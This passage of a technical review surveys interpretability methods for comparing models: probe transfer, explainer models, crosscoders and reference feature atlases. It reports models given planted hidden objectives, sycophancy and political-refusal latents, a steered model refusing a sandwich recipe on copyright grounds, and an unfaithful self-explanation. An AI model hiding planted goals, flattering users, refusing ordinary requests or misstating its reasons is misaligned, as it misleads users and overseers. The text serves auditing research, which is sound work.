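The failures again show that a moved probe can miss a property that the target model represents. Probes for correct math solutions scored 0.52, barely above chance, when moved to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model's own activations scored about 0.79. Probes for correct trivia answers transferred to the same model very well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although that model's own probe worked well. Bakker and Louizos found that probes generally transferred worse to models that answered less accurately. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.95 on the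 70-billion-parameter one, whose own probe scored 0.96, but probes moved in the other direction were not useful.

Alpman and Altun also ran the anchor method on their own tasks. With the same kind of probe, their rotation had a median AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the anchor method. Bakker and Louizos draw their anchors from each task's training data, whereas Alpman and Altun take their standard sentences from a general set of reading-comprehension texts, which may explain some of the gap. A probe moved with one rotation did about as well as a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples from the target, depending on the task, so an analyst who can label sixty answers may not need to move a probe.

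### Why a closer alignment can move a probe worse

Alpman and Altun found that a rotation moved probes between models better than five more flexible maps, even though the flexible maps brought the two models' activations closer together. The flexible maps included ridge regression, which can stretch and squeeze the space, and small neural networks. With 600 sentences, they reached an average cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.71 between mapped and real activations, compared with 0.60 for the rotation. Probes moved with the flexible maps had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 over four tasks, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. With 20,000 sentences, the rotation still fitted the activations least closely but moved probes best.

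The reason is that a fit averages over everything in the activations, and most of what varies between texts has nothing to do with the probe. A direction along which activations vary a lot counts heavily in the average, and one along which they vary little hardly counts. Ridge regression multiplies each direction by roughly

$$\frac{v}{v + \lambda},$$

where $v$ is the variance along that direction and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the map from fitting noise.

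An invented example shows how ridge regression can distort a probe. Suppose activations vary with topic, with a variance of 100, and with evasiveness, with a variance of 1. Evasiveness moves an evasiveness probe's score five times as much as topic does. With $\lambda = 10$, ridge regression keeps 91% of the topic direction and 9% of the evasiveness direction, so topic now moves the score twice as much as evasiveness. The fit is only slightly worse, because evasiveness accounts for only 1% of the variance. A rotation would have fitted no better, but it would have preserved the original five-to-one ratio.

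Alpman and Altun found this pattern in real models. The top quarter of directions accounted for 97% of the variance in their 20,000 sentences, but about 20% of the TruthfulQA probe's weight and 40% of the math probe's weight lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. Probes moved with the rotation had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the target's own probes, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for probes moved with the flexible maps.

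Similarity between the probes' directions also isn't a reliable guide to how well a moved probe works. On the math task, moved and native probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, but the moved probes kept about 95% of the performance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups of texts.

A probe can also fit its source model too closely, so the probe that works best on that model can move worse than a simpler one. The probes that moved best were the simplest, which use only the difference between the average activation with the property and the average without it. More refined probes also correct for how activations vary within each group, which makes them rely more on low-variance directions. These directions match less well between models. On TruthfulQA, a probe with a small correction scored 0.93 when trained on the target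 model and 0.81 when moved to it, while the simplest probe scored 0.87 and 0.82.

The choice of sentences mattered more than their number. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 standard sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten other languages. On an unfamiliar set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it, the crude probe's score rose from 0.78 to 0.89, a bigger gain than they got from 5,000 sentences of the original kind. This agrees with the result on Greek and German. In both studies, a map carried distinctions better when its training text contained many of them.

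Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain in theory why fit and transfer can come apart. Their first result concerns two models that give identical scores to every possible next token. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the models' final activations, both of the same length, and $U_A$ and $U_B$ the matrices that turn them into scores. Then $U_B x^B = U_A x^A$, and if the columns of $U_B$ are independent,

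$$x^B = (U_B^{\top}U_B)^{-1}U_B^{\top}U_A\,x^A.$$

When two models have identical outputs, one model's final activations are a linear function of the other's, so a linear map is the right tool. But an analyst comparing such models has no difference in behavior to describe. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version of the linear result for models that nearly agree. Both versions apply only to the last layer.

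Their second result is more useful here. A set of probes $V$ ignores some directions completely, namely

$$K = \{x : w \cdot x = 0 \text{ for every } w \in V\}.$$

If the same set of probe scores can be read from two models, the parts of their representation spaces that affect those scores correspond exactly, however badly the rest matches. Probe transfer needs only these parts. Lee and Kondor used this idea to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels from Mistral.

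An ontology mismatch can go undetected even when probes transfer successfully. If an analyst moves a hundred probes to a new model and all of them work, she learns that the directions those probes use have counterparts there. But if none of the probes responds to evasiveness, she still doesn't know whether the two models represent evasiveness alike.

### Which model explains another best

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance. An explainer model is more open-ended because it describes an activation or a latent in free-form text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested whether a model can explain its own computations better than other models can.

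They took latents from dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, inserted each latent's direction into an explainer model where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to write the latent's Neuronpedia label. Two of the explainers, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, differed from the target in family or size, so they also had to learn a linear map from the target's space into their own. For 1,550 latents left out of training, an LLM judge scored how closely each new description matched the label. Full activations have no labels, so the researchers used a simulation score like the one described earlier for neurons, both for these and for differences between the activations on two prompts that vary in a single fact. All scores are out of 100.

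| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Latents | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lighter training | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, lighter training | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, lighter training, spaces aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
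| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The gaps are modest for latents and very wide for full activations, where Qwen3-8B scored less than half as much as the target and did worse than copying the label of the most similar latent from the training data. Llama-3.1-8B without any training also beat every explainer from outside its immediate family, although its score is the best of five attempts with the activation at different strengths. Explainers trained on latents apparently learn little that carries over to whole activations unless the activations are in a form they can use.

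Li and colleagues call the advantage privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways that other models can't. The table supports a simpler explanation, that the advantage comes from having an activation space very similar to the target's. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version are different models from the target, but they have such a space, and they described the target's latents as well as the target did.

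The results for the 70B model give a rough idea of how much the fit between spaces matters. In the lower-scoring version, the map between the two spaces started from random numbers. In the other, the researchers first trained it to match the two models' activations on ordinary web text. Compared with a target that had the same lighter training, this closed

$$\frac{74.1 - 63.9}{76.0 - 63.9} \approx 84\%$$

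of the gap on latents. The same calculation gives 56% for full activations and 39% for differences. The remainder is an upper limit on self-access rather than an estimate of it, because a linear map between two models leaves some mismatch even after training. The data needed for training fit the same picture. With 0.8% of the latents, Llama-3.1-8B already reached 71% of its final score from the judge and Qwen3-8B only 35%, probably because Qwen3-8B still had to learn how to read the other model's space.

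One of their experiments avoided the question of fit because the explainers saw only text, so there was no activation to translate. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained explainers to say how its answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behavior exactly in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior exactly in 58.1%.

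This is the paper's best evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, but the model could have that advantage without observing its own internals. An explainer that started as a copy of the target has learned the same facts and makes the same mistakes, so it can predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. An analyst who has the target's weights could use this by fine-tuning a copy as an explainer. For a closed model, she would have to use a different model, which would have the same disadvantage as the Llama explainer here.

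### What an explainer adds to the text

An explainer can describe an activation well without revealing anything about the target model. If the activation comes from a text about Paris, the explainer may recover the word "Paris" and add its own knowledge of the city. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this can account for published results.

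The questions were of a kind common in earlier work, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the target's input. Two copies of the target answered them. One, an explainer trained with a method called LatentQA, received the target's activations, while the other, a baseline, received only the input text and the question.

| Model | Trained explainer with activations | Untrained patching of activations | Text alone |
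|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The activations added nothing on average. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from these imperfect reconstructions. This worked about as well as the trained explainer on most question types, so the explainer may implicitly do much the same thing.

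They also built a test in which the target and the explainer know different things. The descriptions often reflected the explainer's knowledge. When the explainer knew something the target didn't, it made up answers from its own knowledge. This form of ontology mismatch is hard for an analyst to notice, because a description can be fluent while attributing the explainer's concepts to the target.

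Explaining across families worked poorly in their experiments. When Ministral learned to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six question types, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports much better results using Qwen3-4B as the single explainer for several families. Its training method may explain the difference. An adapter first learns to turn another model's activations into inputs from which Qwen3-4B can reproduce the original text. The system then learns to answer questions about the text, using some 950,000 examples.

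With this preparation, Qwen3-4B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations nearly as well as Llama did with the same method. Qwen3-4B scored 0.274 and Llama scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer. Qwen3-4B also scored 0.266 and 0.269 when reading two Gemma models, and 0.299 when reading the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-1.5. The scores are all low, but the small gap between Qwen3-4B and Llama is more evidence that fit between spaces explains most of a model's advantage in explaining itself.

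*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also includes controls for guessing. Qwen3-4B without the adapter did poorly on questions about facts in the text, even after learning the question format, so the full system does read the activations. But every question is about the input text, which an analyst can usually read directly, though the system cannot. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* fairly describes its method as a way to read out recoverable information rather than a causal explanation. One model can learn to recover what another has read, but these questions don't test whether it can also recover how the other model interpreted the text.

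A suitable test would require the explainer to report information that is in the activations but not in the text, such as the unstated assumption by the altered Gemma 2 9B described earlier that its user is female. The text-only baseline of Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues would miss this assumption on most everyday prompts, unless the explainer's training had already suggested it.

### Explanations that predict behavior

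A model can also explain itself in ordinary words. These explanations are often unreliable, but they don't require access to the model's activations, so they are available even for closed models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge such explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do next.

A model first answers a question, for example whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its accuracies in the two conditions, the score is

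$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A predictor that goes from 70% to 79% correct scores 0.3.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more than the replacements, even when the other model was stronger.

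Fit between activation spaces can't explain this, because the explanations are plain text. Mayne and colleagues attribute it at least partly to privileged self-knowledge. As with the hints, a simpler mechanism may be enough to explain it. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, one because of the patient's age and the other because of the chest pain. A model that justifies its answer afterward is likely to weigh the details as it did when answering, while another model weighs them in its own way. Comparing a model with its close siblings, as Li, Guo and colleagues did, would help to distinguish privileged self-knowledge from this simpler mechanism. In either case, a stronger outside model doesn't necessarily give a better explanation of a target's behavior.

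Self-explanations can also mislead, as an analyst should expect of any fluent description. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it violated that principle and swerved into the men.

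The same test would work for a description written with a reader's latents. An analyst could give a predictor some of the new model's answers, with and without the description, and check how much the description improves its predictions of the other answers. If the description omits the model's habit of switching to an easier question, the predictor will keep making mistakes on hard questions, and the analyst could examine those questions to find what the description missed.

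## Dictionaries shared by several models, and what they leave over

Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because even two dictionaries for the same model differ. Researchers can avoid this by training one dictionary on all the models they want to compare. Each latent then has the same number and label in every model, and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct in one model may be something the others lack.

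### One code, several decoders

The crosscoder described earlier works for any number of models. A latent has one value $f$ per token but a separate direction in each model. If its direction in one model has almost no length, it contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction, and researchers used to conclude that the concept was absent there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often wrong. They used an ordinary crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and 3,176 latents seemed to belong only to the chat version. Most of them failed a check of whether they really did.

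The cause is the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

$$f\,(\|d^{base}\| + \|d^{chat}\|).$$

This penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty on a contribution of size $c$ is $0.3c$. For a true contribution $t$, the sum of squared error and penalty, $(t-c)^2 + 0.3c$, is smallest at $c = t - 0.15$, or at $c = 0$ if $t - 0.15$ is negative. The chat model's contribution shrinks to 0.85 and the base model's disappears, so a concept that both models use looks exclusive to the chat model.

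The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. For one latent with directions of length 1 in both models, the penalty is $f(1+1) = 2f$. For two latents that always fire together, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model, the penalty is $f + f = 2f$. Training therefore doesn't favor the single latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

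Their check takes a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and asks how much of it would help to reconstruct the base model's activations $x_t^{base}$:

$$\beta^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta f_t\, d^{chat} - x_t^{base}\right\|^2.$$

They compute $\beta^{chat}$ in the same way and divide the first value by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

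The remedy, called BatchTopK, is to drop the penalty and keep only the strongest latents, with a fixed average number per token across a batch. Training then no longer penalizes a weak direction, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited places instead of one. Using BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues found latents specific to the chat model for false information, personal questions and several triggers of refusal. Later work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses BatchTopK for this reason.

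A shared dictionary doesn't remove every difficulty. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, with an ordinary one. The latents did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive, so the number of exclusive latents depends on the cutoff the researchers choose. Crosscoders that group latents into blocks can also make two differences look like one shared concept. In tests on artificial data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that a concept from one model often ended up in the same block as an unrelated concept from the other.

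### Latents reserved for one model

Even without the penalty, a crosscoder has a bias toward shared latents, because a latent that both models use reduces two reconstruction errors at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. To counter this, they divide the latents into a shared set $S$ and two reserved sets, $R_A$ and $R_B$. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

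$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in S \cup R_A} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in S \cup R_B} f_i\, d_i^B.$$

A latent in $R_A$, the set reserved for model A, has no direction in model B, so training to reduce B's reconstruction error can't make it a shared latent. In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 6,554 of 131,072 latents for each model. On artificial data with 51 concepts exclusive to each model, this design recovered more of those concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

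Qwen3-8B had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made it produce something like propaganda, and weakening the latent made its answer more truthful. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's "debt trap" diplomacy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a latent for American exceptionalism.

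In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened this latent, the model refused on copyright grounds to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents, but they had not known about this one, so it is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

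Most of the reserved latents matched no meaningful difference in behavior. Training tends to fill the 6,554 reserved places whether or not the models differ in that many ways. The results also depended on the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs, but the narrower Chinese latents and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two.

To pick out interesting latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model label them and flag any related to possible harm. This method could easily miss an important difference whose label sounds harmless. For example, one latent makes GPT-OSS-20B say it is ChatGPT, but its label was a general one about OpenAI.

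They also gave latents an exclusivity score. They used a stitch like those in the previous section to move a latent's direction to the other model, steered both models with it, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The less similar the effects, the higher the score. One Llama latent with the top score stands for floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe a floating resort, while Qwen produced repetitive sentences about "the user". Qwen surely has the concept of an island, so the stitch probably failed, much as the direction for Greek failed to transfer between two Gemma models that could both write Greek. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive latent has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept.

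In a more encouraging test of the shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy in Llama, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did. But no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so an analyst who reads the labels one at a time could miss sycophancy even in a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

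### One dictionary for four models

An ordinary crosscoder needs all its models to compute the latents, which is inconvenient for an analyst who wants to examine only one of them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents that works with each model alone. They used four base models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

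Each model has its own encoder, which turns an activation into a code $a_m$ with one entry per latent. Ognev and colleagues scale each code to length 1, add up the four codes, and keep the latents with the highest totals:

$$I = \mathrm{Top}_{128}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

All four models must then use these 128 latents, though each keeps its own values for them. Without the scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the vote because its activations are far larger than the others'. In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, which prepares each model to work alone.

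The training loss has two main parts. With $N$ models and $E$ for the relative reconstruction error, they are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \ne m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}).$$

Each model's code must rebuild that model's own activation (the left part) and, after an adjustment for scale, every other model's activation (the right part).

When each model worked alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that four separate dictionaries explained. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same data explained only 57.4%. The models also used many of the same latents. Each used 128 per token, and on average 59 of these were common to all four. The median correlation between a latent's values in two models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for latents from separate dictionaries that the researchers had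 matched as well as possible.

### How much of the sharing comes from the loss

Agreement between the models is less surprising when the training loss rewards it. Ognev and colleagues tested this by removing the right-hand part of the loss in an earlier setup with less data.

| Measure | Full loss | Without rebuilding other models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, relative to separate dictionaries | 94.5% | 94.3% |
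| Variance of one model explained by another's code | 60.2% | 4.2% |
| Median correlation of a latent's values across models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| Strongest 50 positions of a latent that all four models share | 20 | 10 |

The top row barely changes, so a dictionary can reconstruct all four models equally well whether or not its latents line up closely across them. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the models divide up text in the same way. The training loss produces much of the measured agreement, and some pressure to agree remains even in the right-hand column, because the models still had to select latents together.

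However, the loss can reward a shared solution only if one exists. One dictionary works for four model families and loses only 3.4% of the explained variance, which is real evidence that the models contain much of the same information in a form that simple encoders can extract. The models differ more in how they use it. Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same latent in different models and listed the 30 words it promoted most in each. The median overlap was 19%, compared with none for mismatched latents. They note that this is a lower bound, because one model may promote a Chinese word where another promotes its English equivalent.

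Some of the agreement also comes from the text itself. All four models read the same words, so a latent for the word "free" will fire in the same places in any model that can tell words apart. Training a shared dictionary on copies of the models with random weights would show how much agreement comes from the text alone.

Attaching a new model is a stronger test, because the existing latents can't adapt to it. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and the original models' encoders and decoders, then trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. In four trials, they trained the dictionary on three of the models and attached the fourth. The attached model's explained variance was at least 97% of that achieved with its own separate dictionary, and its latents correlated with the other models' as closely as if it had been included in the original training. The method also worked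 for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B and for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture.

With the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B attached too, the frozen dictionary did as well as a separate one. This doesn't show that chat training adds no new concepts, because the test text came from educational web pages, which give a chat model little occasion to refuse a request or flatter a user.

### Which labels carry over

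Sharing a dictionary saves the most work if a label written for one model holds for the others. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and scored their labels with FADE, described earlier. To test transfer, they kept only latents whose label reached a clarity of at least 0.9 in at least one model. With one label per latent, 17.2% passed, and the average clarity of these labels across all four models was 0.85. When they wrote a label from each model's examples and used the clearest one for each latent, 30% passed, and the average clarity was 0.89.

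Labels that were clear for one model were mostly clear for all of them, but the filter excluded 70% to 83% of the latents, so this result covers the ones that are easiest to name. Separate dictionaries did no better on a similar filter, so the problem isn't specific to the shared dictionary. For one excluded latent, the examples from three models led to the label "word-initial uppercase fragment", while those from Llama led to "class or gourmet".

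Without the filter, the clarity scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. A label that is equally bad in every model also raises this correlation, which weakens the result. In another test, the examples from all four models led to the same concept for 88 of 90 latents, but the researchers had chosen latents that many models used and whose values were highly correlated.

A targeted search produced the results most relevant to describing behavior. Ognev and colleagues took 13 kinds of concept known from earlier research and looked for latents that responded to them in all four models. Most candidates failed, but those that passed included a latent for hedging words such as "perhaps" and one for praise in both English and French. An analyst could use the hedging latent to compare how cautiously several models write.

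Ognev and colleagues found 24 latents, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. That number can't be compared with the 6,554 places in their dictionary that Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved for each model, because both numbers largely reflect how the dictionaries were designed. Ognev and colleagues' loss penalizes a latent that helps only one model, so a concept unique to that model is more likely to be part of the variance that the dictionary doesn't explain.

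### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che (2026) examine this unexplained part in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They take the vocabulary of a group of known models as fixed and measure how much of a new model falls outside it, which makes theirs the most direct measurement of ontology mismatch so far.

They first train a dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of $k$ reference models. For each token, an encoder $E$ computes a code from all the panel's activations, and each model has a decoder $D_i$:

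$$z = E(x^1, \dots, x^k), \qquad \hat{x}^i = D_i z.$$

They then freeze the atlas. When a new target arrives, they run the target and the panel on the same ordinary text and fit a single linear decoder $D_*$ that predicts the target's activations $x^*$ from the panel's code. Whatever it can't predict is the residual:

$$\hat{x}^* = D_* z, \qquad r = x^* - D_* z.$$

Finally, they train a second dictionary on $r$. Its latents need new labels, while the atlas keeps the labels it has.

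The computation of $z$ doesn't use the target's activations, so the atlas describes the target by what the panel models represent when they read the same text. The residual contains whatever a linear function of $z$ misses.

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so each of the two is a panel member in one atlas and an outsider in the other. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the increase in the model's prediction loss when its reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

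| Model | Role | FVU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Panel member | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Held out | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Panel member | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | Held out | 0.59 | 0.27 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of what Qwen represents lies outside the panel's vocabulary. The atlas misses 53% of Qwen's variance even when Qwen helped to train it, and

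$$\frac{0.53}{0.73} \approx 73\%.$$

So nearly three quarters of the variance left unexplained for an outsider would be unexplained even for a member. The increase of 0.20 is therefore a better estimate of how much of the outsider lies outside the panel than its total FVU, which Wu and Che describe as the measure. By this estimate, Qwen is no more foreign than Mistral, whose FVU rose by 0.24, though the comparison is a little rough because the two atlases have different panels.

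Even the increase probably overstates how many concepts the panel lacks. Suppose every panel model has a concept of being tested, but a certain question activates it only in the target. The panel's code for that question won't include the concept, so the concept ends up in the residual even though the atlas has a latent for it. The residual then reflects a real difference in how the models use a concept they share.

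Ognev and colleagues' experiments suggest that giving each model its own encoder matters a lot. They attached models to their own frozen dictionary with only a decoder, as Wu and Che did. Gemma reached 79.5% of the variance that its separate dictionary explained, compared with 98.4% when it also had its own encoder. For Qwen3.5-2B, the figures were 88.1% and 97.2%. Adding an encoder thus closed about nine tenths of Gemma's shortfall and three quarters of Qwen3.5-2B's. These shares may not carry over to Wu and Che's work, which used larger models and a different dictionary.

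### Why a small share of variance can matter

The table also shows that FVU is a poor predictor of the effect on a model's behavior. When Qwen is a panel member, more than half of its variance is left unexplained, but its predictions hardly get worse. When Mistral is an outsider, the unexplained share is only slightly larger, but its loss rises about five times as much as Qwen's.

Wu and Che measure the effect on predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as well. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $v$ as the next one, and $q(v)$ is the probability after the replacement, the divergence is

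$$\sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the predictions don't change. For Qwen it was about 0.18 as a panel member and 1.25 as an outsider. Since $e^{-0.18} \approx 0.84$ and $e^{-1.25} \approx 0.29$, a token that the original model would choose typically keeps 84% of its probability in the first case and 29% in the second. The FVU rose by a little over a third while the divergence rose sevenfold, so the extra variance that the atlas missed was unusually important to Qwen's predictions. Mistral's divergence as an outsider was 0.43, within the range for panel members.

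Variance and importance come apart because variance depends on how often and how strongly a direction is active, while its effect depends on what the rest of the model does with it. Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and a direction for refusing is active with a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens. It contributes

$$10^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 1,$$

or 0.1% of the total. If each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the score of the word that opens a refusal, the direction adds 5, which multiplies the odds of that word by $e^5 \approx 148$. A probability of 1% becomes 60%. A dictionary could leave this direction out, explain 99.9% of the variance, and lose the refusals.

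Conversely, a direction with large values may have little effect on the output. Wu and Che report that a few dimensions with extremely large values were the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. This may explain part of Qwen's high FVU as a panel member.

The KL divergence is closer to what an analyst cares about, but it is also an average. If the missing part matters on one token in 1,000 and causes a divergence of 5 there, it adds only 0.005 to the average. A behavior that occurs only in conversations may have no effect on an average measured on ordinary web text.

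### Planted objectives in the residual

Wu and Che tested whether the residual contains behaviors that matter by planting some in Mistral and Qwen. Each altered model had a small set of additional weights that gave it one of three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy, or advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity.

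They fitted $D_*$ on neutral text and collected each model's answers to two sets of prompts, one that brought out its objective and a harmless one that did not. They then trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the residuals from these answers and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on answers to the first set. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model family. For comparison, they trained an ordinary dictionary and a two-model crosscoder on the altered Mistral models. The best latent for the objective had an average rank of 12 in the ordinary dictionary and 9 in the crosscoder.

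The ranking depended on prompts that Wu and Che had chosen to elicit the objective. An analyst who doesn't suspect a dessert promotion has no such prompts. If she had them, she could find the objective by reading the answers, all of which displayed it. These behaviors were therefore much easier to find than the unstated assumption about the user's sex in the altered Gemma model described earlier.

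The comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair either. The residual dictionary learned from the answers that contained the objective, which supplied about 59% of its training tokens in the dessert test on Mistral. The other two dictionaries each used 400 million tokens, far more than a few hundred answers can supply, so most of their training text probably had nothing to do with the objective. Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to subtracting what the panel shares, but to confirm this they would need to train an ordinary dictionary on the same answers without the subtraction. An analyst who reads the top twenty latents would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods.

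Subtracting the top six residual directions while the models wrote reduced the share of answers showing the objective from 100% to zero. This is good evidence that the directions affect the behavior. Wu and Che also report that the harmless answers stayed free of the objective, but they had been free of it before, so this doesn't rule out other damage, such as answers becoming generic.

The experiment also provides a real example of a small residual that contains an important behavior. For the altered Mistral models, $D_*$ left only 11.7% of the variance on neutral text unexplained, but the planted objective was still recoverable from the remainder. This figure is far below the 0.59 for unaltered Mistral, perhaps because the table gives an FVU per dimension. Residuals are therefore comparable only if researchers computed them the same way.

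### A difference relative to the panel

Wu and Che also looked for a difference that nobody had planted, by comparing 96 political answers by Qwen with 96 neutral ones. The atlas had latents for the political topics, such as demonstrations, surveillance and disputed elections. The residual had a group of latents for a way of framing those topics, including latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights.

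Wu and Che tested the effect on two sets of 20 prompts, chosen because Qwen always refused to answer one set and always used a law-and-order framing on the other. Weakening the residual directions reduced refusals to 64% and the framing to 42%, while answers to 100 control prompts on subjects such as mathematics and recipes were essentially unchanged. The directions clearly influence how Qwen answers these prompts. But because the prompts were selected this way and an automatic rubric scored the answers, the figures can't be used to estimate how Qwen treats politics in general.

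The finding also depends on the panel, which consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, all from Western developers. Wu and Che point out that with models more closely related to Qwen in the panel, the atlas might include the same framing. The residual would then no longer contain it, even though Qwen's behavior would be unchanged. Mistral's residual also had political latents of its own, for example on denying permits for protests.

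If the atlas captures a trait that the target shares with every panel member, that trait can't appear in the residual. Suppose all the models flatter their users. The atlas then has latents for flattery, $D_*$ gives each of them a direction in the target, and the subtraction removes them. If the target represents flattery twice as strongly as the panel does, the fitted directions are longer, and the residual is still empty. An analyst who reads only the residual would correctly conclude that the target is normal for this panel, but would miss the flattery that all the models share.

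The panel's models read the target's answers instead of writing their own, so the code records what they recognize in the text. If they recognize flattery, much of the target's flattery may end up in the atlas part of the description, even if those models don't flatter anyone. An analyst who cares about such a trait has to look for it there by its label, despite the problems with labels.

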